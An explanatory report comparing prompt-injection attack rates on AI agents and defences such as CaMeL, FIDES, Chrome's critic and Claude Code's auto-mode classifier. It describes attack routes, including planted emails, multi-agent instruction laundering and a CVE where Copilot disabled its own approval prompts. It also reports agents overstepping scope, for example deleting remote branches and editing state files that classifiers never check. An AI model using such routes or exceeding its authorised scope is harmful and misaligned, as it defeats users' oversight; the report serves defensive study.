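The comparison did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, because both agents browsed the web through a generic wrapper that Trajectory Labs had built. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, since a deployment might have other safeguards. The wrapper may also have affected the comparison, since the OpenAI model did worse on tasks that involved using a browser through screenshots.

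GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

Even more importantly, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, so the attacks were not tuned to any model in the comparison. That makes the comparison fairer, but a determined attacker would refine attacks against the current product. Published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

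Failure rates for essentially the same model can also vary widely with the set of attacks used. Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, failed at most twice in 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test with auto mode off.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary in the same way:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
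| Known attacks through connectors, August version (OpenAI) | 0% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red (OpenAI) | 0.05% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex in Auto-review mode (Anthropic) | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex in Full Access mode (Anthropic) | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts (OpenAI) | 27.0% |

All five figures can be correct, because they cover different attacks, settings and versions, and the last one is for a series of attempts. A buyer who saw only one of them could reasonably conclude that the model was almost immune or easy to hijack, depending on the figure.

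### What happens over many attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applying this formula to the Trajectory Labs rates gives:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
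|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 5.83% | 45% | More than 99% |
| 19.03% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A low success rate per attempt can therefore still give an attacker who sends a hundred emails a high chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.09%, that chance would be about 60% over a thousand independent attempts.

Real attempts are often not independent, and the formula can then be badly wrong. VentureBeat reported a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, the chance of at least one success should pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

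This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few attempts, while many repeated attempts on the hard ones achieve nothing. Averaging the two makes persistence look more effective than it is. The formula is more accurate for an attacker who keeps inventing new attacks, but it may underestimate one who learns from each failure.

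The same issue affects what a reader can conclude from zero successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^720, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.42%. The true rate is therefore below roughly 0.42% with 95% confidence.

But Trajectory Labs had only 72 distinct scenarios. If an agent that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the other nine runs add no information, and the correct calculation uses (1 − p)^72, which raises the upper limit to about 4.1%, almost ten times as high. The repeats presumably add some information, so the best limit lies between the two. Testing three Claude models doesn't solve the problem, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

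These limits are the highest rates reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate could be much lower. Still, if 4% of similar scenarios could defeat the agent, an attacker who tried 25 different ones would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test, even if the same scenarios were run more often.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

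The 6,000-email challenge that Willison described is more encouraging than these calculations. Fernando Irarrázaval ran it with an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and kept the secret in a file the assistant could read. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that 1,600 senders had made 4,000 attempts by 20 February. Attempts had reached 6,000 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June.

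The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with only about 15 lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal the file or follow emailed instructions to run commands or send data out. People posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Willison thought the result matched his impression that model training has made injection attacks much harder to carry out. In March he had said he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections because they are not deterministic.

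The set-up favoured the defender. Most of the attacks were self-contained emails, and Irarrázaval thinks longer exchanges would have been more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks the assistant began to skip emails that looked like further attempts, and he had to restart it several times. It also wrote in its memory that the volume of mail suggested a security exercise. An ordinary attack arrives among legitimate messages, without that warning. The assistant could also succeed by refusing every request in an email, but many people want an assistant that acts on some of them.

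In the graphical interface test, 17.8% of single attempts against the same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded. But VentureBeat reported that the model, without any safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Its record against email injections therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent that operates a computer screen.

One strong automated attacker may outperform thousands of volunteers. When OpenAI set GPT-Red and human testers against GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

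## Keeping untrusted data away from an agent's decisions by design

With training and filtering, the same model still reads a stranger's email and decides which tool to call next. Some researchers have split these tasks between separate models with ordinary software between them, so that an email can't add actions to the agent's plan even if it misleads the model that reads it. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in March 2025. It has some of the strongest published guarantees against injection. Google and Microsoft have since shipped parts of this research, mostly in weaker or optional forms.

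### Two models and a controller

CaMeL grew out of *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed pairing a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A conventional program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and summarize VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it to the user, so the privileged model processes only the two variable names.

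A planted instruction can spoil the summary, but the model that reads the instruction can't send mail. Willison still called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build and to give users a worse experience. A single mistake that leaked untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found that a planted instruction can misdirect a message without changing the assistant's planned steps. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to pick out the address, and a planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the reminder to the attacker, and it would do the same with a confidential document meant for Bob.

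### CaMeL on the email example

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time and keeps records as it goes. Willison (2025) works through the example of the reminder to Bob in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Before it has read any email, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program has three steps: get the last email, use the quarantined model to get Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.

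The interpreter then runs the first step and stores the email in a variable. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the data came from and who may read it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address, so it would reject a paragraph of instructions. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as equally untrusted.

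Before the last step, the interpreter checks the email tool's policy, which in this example allows mail only to trusted recipients. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. If the user already trusts Bob's address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to confirm.

The inbox attack fails earlier because a program written to summarise the inbox has no step that forwards mail. It would fail against any plan fixed in advance for the same reason.

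### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions and the movement of data separately. The protection for actions holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the program's flow, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states. Many useful programs break this condition slightly. If the user wants a calendar event created only when an email asks for a meeting, the content of the email decides whether that step runs. An attacker can then choose among the paths in the plan but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

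Data protection in CaMeL depends entirely on its policies. Without a policy for outgoing mail, CaMeL would send Bob's reminder to the attacker's address, as the dual-model design would.

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list four properties a secure agent needs and credit CaMeL with fully enforcing two of them: the agent's actions come from the user's instructions, and its data goes only where it is allowed to go. But CaMeL doesn't stop untrusted text from distorting the agent's judgement. For example, a submitted paper that praises itself can get a better review from an agent without triggering any forbidden tool call. CaMeL also assumes that tools work as described, so it doesn't protect against malicious ones.

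Even the two properties that CaMeL enforces are weaker in its code than in its design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that the interpreter can lose track of where a value came from. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an untrusted email meets some condition. If the email doesn't meet it, the line never runs and the variable stays marked as trusted, although its unchanged value reveals that the email didn't meet the condition. A single leak gives away one bit, which most information-tracking systems tolerate. But CaMeL retries failed programs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that repeated retries can reveal more.

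A larger problem appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans exactly. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

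The data leaked even though each agent had kept its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the new channel.

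### FIDES and the design patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft researchers. FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the planning model sees each result before choosing the next action, but hides the risky parts of the results. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no. Such an answer has almost no room for a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

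Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against an ordinary planner, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policies switched off and to zero with them on. The 21 succeeded because the planner could still bring untrusted text into its context, and only the policies stopped it from acting on that text.

The 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is broader and less formal. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to build narrower agents, including CaMeL's approach and the plan-then-execute design. In the most restrictive, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order, and never sees the results. In another, a separate, isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is, say, an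 invoice. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification but can't affect the other files.

They also apply the patterns to ten kinds of application. They think a fixed plan would make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because the right actions rarely depend on what strangers write. But when the user replies to an attacker, a hidden instruction could still shape the contents of the reply.

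### What Google put into Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google protects Chrome's agent, which can browse and shop for the user. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, and Parker acknowledges that this makes it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page. Parker writes that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design.

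In Chrome, Google kept CaMeL's idea of isolating one model from untrusted text, but applied it to the model that reviews actions instead of the one that plans them. CaMeL's isolated model writes the plan, and ordinary code enforces the policies. Chrome's isolated model, the critic, reviews actions that an exposed planner has already chosen, and it can misjudge them. Parker says only that a web page can't poison the critic directly. A page that has taken over the planner might still influence the critic through the action the planner proposes. The critic could presumably approve an action that fits the user's goal and also suits the attacker, such as buying the right shirt from the wrong seller.

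Chrome's limits on websites are closer to the original research because the browser enforces them. For each task, a gating function that sees no web content decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one set of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second set. Parker says Google started with the simpler version because it's hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affect people's tasks.

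Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic in similar terms, again as partly inspired by CaMeL. Neither post reports how many attacks the critic stops.

Chrome ships a reduced version of CaMeL's idea, which doesn't meet the definition of "intact". Google never claimed otherwise, and it had a practical reason to change the design. A browser agent often has to look at a page to find out which button to press, so a plan written beforehand can't specify the button.

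### What Microsoft put into its developer tools

Microsoft has shipped something much closer to the published design. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental and stays off until a developer adds a security configuration. Once on, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default, much as in the paper.

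The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. An attacker files a report with a planted instruction to read a secret file and post its contents as a comment. Even if the model fails to recognise the attack and opens the file, the framework marks the contents as private. It then blocks the comment, because the agent has private data in its context and the comment would be public.

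Microsoft's framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, planted text can get through as if the developer had written it. Microsoft is considering the opposite default and has asked developers for feedback. The current rules can also be too strict, because once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the text.

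A later post, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, describes a version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that people can use directly. This version is also experimental, and users must turn it on with a feature flag. It covers selected tools from GitHub's own server and doesn't yet support other companies' servers. If the user enables labeling, GitHub's server marks data from public repositories as untrusted and data from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple, but it could mislabel a stranger's text as trusted if an employee has pasted it into a private repository. According to the post, GitHub's agentic workflows take a similar approach.

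| Design | Does the planning model read untrusted text? | What checks its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | No | No policy on where data goes |
| CaMeL | No | Policies in ordinary code |
| FIDES | Only if it asks to | Policies in ordinary code |
| Chrome's agent | Yes | A second model, limits on sites and user confirmations |
| Agent Framework, FIDES off (default) | Yes | Whatever the developer adds |
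| Agent Framework, FIDES on | Not by default | Policies in ordinary code |

### Why products have been slow to adopt these designs

Developers can build such a system without a vendor's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that they can put these defences on top of commercial models without retraining them. The most obvious obstacle is that protected agents finish fewer tasks.

In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solves about 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other tests found larger losses. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and its average success rate across the four environments fell from about 84% with an ordinary planner to 50% with FIDES and its policies on. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that require several agents, where it lowered the success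 rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. They set no policies, so the losses came only from CaMeL's split between models.

The loss is smaller with better models, averaging 13.4 points for the two strongest in that test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But stronger models also resist more attacks on their own, which makes the protection look less valuable. In the same researchers' injection test, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. A product team with those figures might reasonably decide that CaMeL prevents too few attacks to justify the many tasks it leaves unfinished.

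That conclusion would rest on a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score of zero as evidence of general robustness. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 19% of attempts when Trajectory Labs tested it in Codex with full access. A design like CaMeL is most valuable against attacks that no benchmark includes yet, so benchmarks will tend to understate its benefit while measuring its drawbacks accurately.

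The extra computation is a weaker explanation. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters because it writes programs longer than ordinary tool requests. Calls to the quarantined model add more time, although Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a smaller, cheaper model could do that job. Costa and colleagues hadn't optimised FIDES for speed. But vendors already pay for extra models when they think the protection is worthwhile. For example, Chrome runs its critic on every proposed action and a classifier on every page the agent sees.

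Writing policies is a more serious obstacle. The CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users have to specify the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that anything requiring users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". Developers have work to do as well. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's results before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. A developer connecting a new server to Microsoft's experimental gateway has to write an output format and a labelling function for each tool, and write or choose a policy for it.

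A company can do this once for a few tools of its own. It's much harder when an agent connects to whatever tools its users install, which may be why Copilot CLI's support began with GitHub's own server. Microsoft suggests inferring labels from the descriptions that many tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data. This would save a lot of work, but the protection would depend on those descriptions being accurate.

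Like any plan fixed in advance, a CaMeL program also works poorly for tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this problem. In some of the industrial tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The agent that had asked for the data didn't notice and carried on with its program.

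Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read:

| Environment | Tasks that depend on the data |
|---|---|
| Office work | 5% |
| Travel | 10% |
| Slack | 42.9% |
| Banking | 43.8% |

These shares amount to about 20 of the 97 tasks. Li and colleagues, using a narrower test, counted only six that force an agent to change its plan. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks these tasks because an injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in a document. A stronger model can write better programs and use variables more reliably, but it can't remove the conflict between completing these tasks and blocking injections. The user or a policy has to specify which documents the agent may obey.

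This limitation probably explains the slow adoption more than cost does, at least for the most popular products. Coding agents read error messages to decide what to try next, and browser agents work from whatever is on the page. Companies sell both as general assistants. Willison praised the proposal by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues to limit agents to narrower tasks but observed that this is "not a popular trade-off".

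### The case for partial adoption

A vendor can get some of the benefit without rebuilding its whole agent. Microsoft's later post describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub's server, in which a stranger's public post led the agent to copy private code into a public comment. A rule that bars an agent from posting in public once it has read both untrusted and private material prevents this attack. The rule applies however the attacker words the request, so it stops every variation that uses the tools it covers. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

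The same labels can prevent mistakes when there is no attacker. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both, which means only Alex. The agent therefore can't send Marco the figures without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have replied without asking.

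Office assistants are a promising first use for strict designs. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks need a plan that depends on the data. A vendor could therefore use a strict design for summaries, searches and routine replies, and leave open-ended requests to an ordinary agent with other safeguards. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 59% of the office tasks, compared with 75% for an undefended planner. Much of that gap came from the model's mistakes with variables, which newer models should make less often.

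Partial adoption removes a class of attack only where the rule covers every route the attack could take. An unlabelled tool in Agent Framework or an unsupported server in Copilot CLI leaves a way around the rule, as does a second agent that accepts the first one's output as instructions. In Chrome, the site limits can keep a hijacked agent away from the user's bank during a search for shirts, unless the gating function has approved the bank's site. They do not stop a hostile shop from misleading the agent about the shirts.

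## Approval prompts and the classifiers that replace them

When a fixed rule can't determine whether an action is safe, many agents ask the user. CaMeL can ask before it emails an unfamiliar address, and Chrome's agent asks before certain steps. Coding agents have relied on these approval prompts more than most other agents, because how much damage a shell command can do depends on the project. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a second model that can answer the prompts for the user, and Anthropic has since made its version the default.

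### How people use approval prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code's default until August 2026, the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. This is a strong safeguard if the user knows the project and reads every prompt.

Users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stop paying close attention to them.

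A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most prompts are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read some dialogs, although they may reject a plan only because they want a different approach.

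Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any program.

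*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same kind of rule. It adds that frustration with prompts drives people to Full Access mode, where Codex runs without a sandbox.

An agent can run commands or send data without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code doesn't make up for careless approvals. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

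### A test with planted commands

Anthropic tried to measure approval fatigue directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode, Anthropic's classifier, blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and auto mode's rate stayed flat.

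In this setting, human review added almost nothing to the classifier's. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study may overstate how badly people review their own work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and they knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it measured. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and so give more of the answers late in a session.

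The test also favoured the classifier. Clearly dangerous commands are easy to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the testers' ordinary commands auto mode would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product. Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode, and it's hard to attribute a gap that large entirely to the set-up.

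Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

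### Approvals that no user gave

Approval can also fail because the software treats the user as having consented when they haven't. CVE-2025-53773, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could change the setting that determined whether it had to ask for approval. A planted instruction could therefore get Copilot to turn off its own approval prompts and then act without them.

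Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a different flaw, which became public in July 2026. It accepted clicks that no user had made. Software can generate clicks, so a click on an approval button is evidence of consent only if the program checks where the click came from.

Users could not have prevented either problem by reading prompts more carefully. The remedy is to keep the approval mechanism out of the agent's reach. For example, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a project's settings files can't put a Claude Code session into bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't switch off the checks for whoever opens it. In auto mode, changes to certain protected files also go to the classifier, even if the user has a rule that allows them.

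### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode mainly to stop what it calls overeager behaviour, where an agent is trying to help but goes too far. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. The classifier is also meant to catch honest mistakes about what an action will affect. It assesses actions regardless of motive, so it can block a hijacked agent too.

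Most actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic described the system in March, it sorts each one into a tier:

- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
- Tier 2 covers file edits inside the project, which run without review because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
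- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. These go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. This saves time and money because only flagged actions need the longer analysis.

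Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. If a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned.

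This makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search of the user's jobs or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepted this to protect against injection. It also found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it had access to everything. When it was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

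The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. They include more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

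An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which receives its instructions as if they came from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion in their chain of CaMeL agents. Auto mode therefore checks the delegated task before the second agent starts, while it is still clear that the first agent, not the user, wrote it. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, but that check only adds a warning.

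### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published results for both stages in March. False positives are harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and false negatives are dangerous ones that it lets through:

| | False positives in 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives in 52 real overeager actions | False negatives in 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
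| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked calls from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the first stage alone would, at these rates, block about nine of them along with roughly 850 harmless calls. Both stages together would block about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. Most of the blocks would still be mistakes, but there would be few enough for the agent to keep working, which is why Anthropic would accept missing more dangerous calls.

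The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30% (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples), compared with about 4% to 7% for the synthetic attempts.

The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 cases. They come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude damage that nobody noticed. The users were Anthropic staff, who may give clearer or more technical instructions than other users.

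In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

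### The 81% result on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent evaluation. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as clearing out old files. Each had a clear goal but left its scope or risk unstated. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with a predefined answer about what the agent was allowed to change.

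Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and say the two results don't contradict each other.

Part of the difference arises because the classifier doesn't check every action. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project, which tier 2 approves without running the classifier. When the command-line tool for a job was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state to get the same effect. On clean-up tasks, the false-negative rate reached 92.9%. Such edits may be less common in real companies, where the state of a computing cluster is rarely stored in a file in the user's project. But real projects do contain files with effects outside the project, such as those that control how software is deployed.

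Coverage doesn't explain all of the difference. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far among the 160 it evaluated, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The choice of cases matters more for these results. A person had already recognised Anthropic's 52 actions as mistakes, while Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made the mistakes hard to recognise.

A product's overall miss rate would depend on how often its users write such requests, which neither test measured. If 5% of dangerous actions came from requests like those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 20% overall. If half came from such requests, it would miss about 49%.

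Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the benchmark in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request that stated which objects the agent could change, and had the products' checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved after the request stated the scope |
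|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

With the original requests, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any checker could tell the two kinds of action apart. The table isn't a fair ranking, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The results also vary by chance. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes.

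The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files when the answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files. A careful person who saw only the request could easily have approved the same action.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. Yang and colleagues repeated the complete tasks with the scope sentence added, and in 384 runs none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action for the checkers to catch. A brief, clear statement of scope from the user may therefore prevent more damage than a better classifier, at least when the user knows the limits and remembers to mention them.

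Claude Code users can set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish its changes, and the classifier then blocks actions that would violate those limits. But the classifier rereads the conversation to find the limits at every check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

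The missing information doesn't fully excuse auto mode. In March, Anthropic gave examples of actions that auto mode was designed to block. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches and it deletes remote ones. In another, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Branch clean-up and job cancellation are two of the benchmark's four task types. Under Anthropic's policy, an unclear request should lead to a block or a question, but the classifier often approved the action.

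### What a checker can't see

Hiding tool results from the classifier made some of these mistakes more likely. To isolate the effect, Yang and colleagues tested nine models as checkers, using the same procedure for each. Even when the request stated the scope, the checkers missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. The command identified a job only by its number, and the job's owner was named in an earlier tool result. The tests contained no planted instructions aimed at the checkers, so they don't show how much protection from injection a vendor would lose by letting its classifier see tool outputs.

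A stronger model wasn't a simple solution either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

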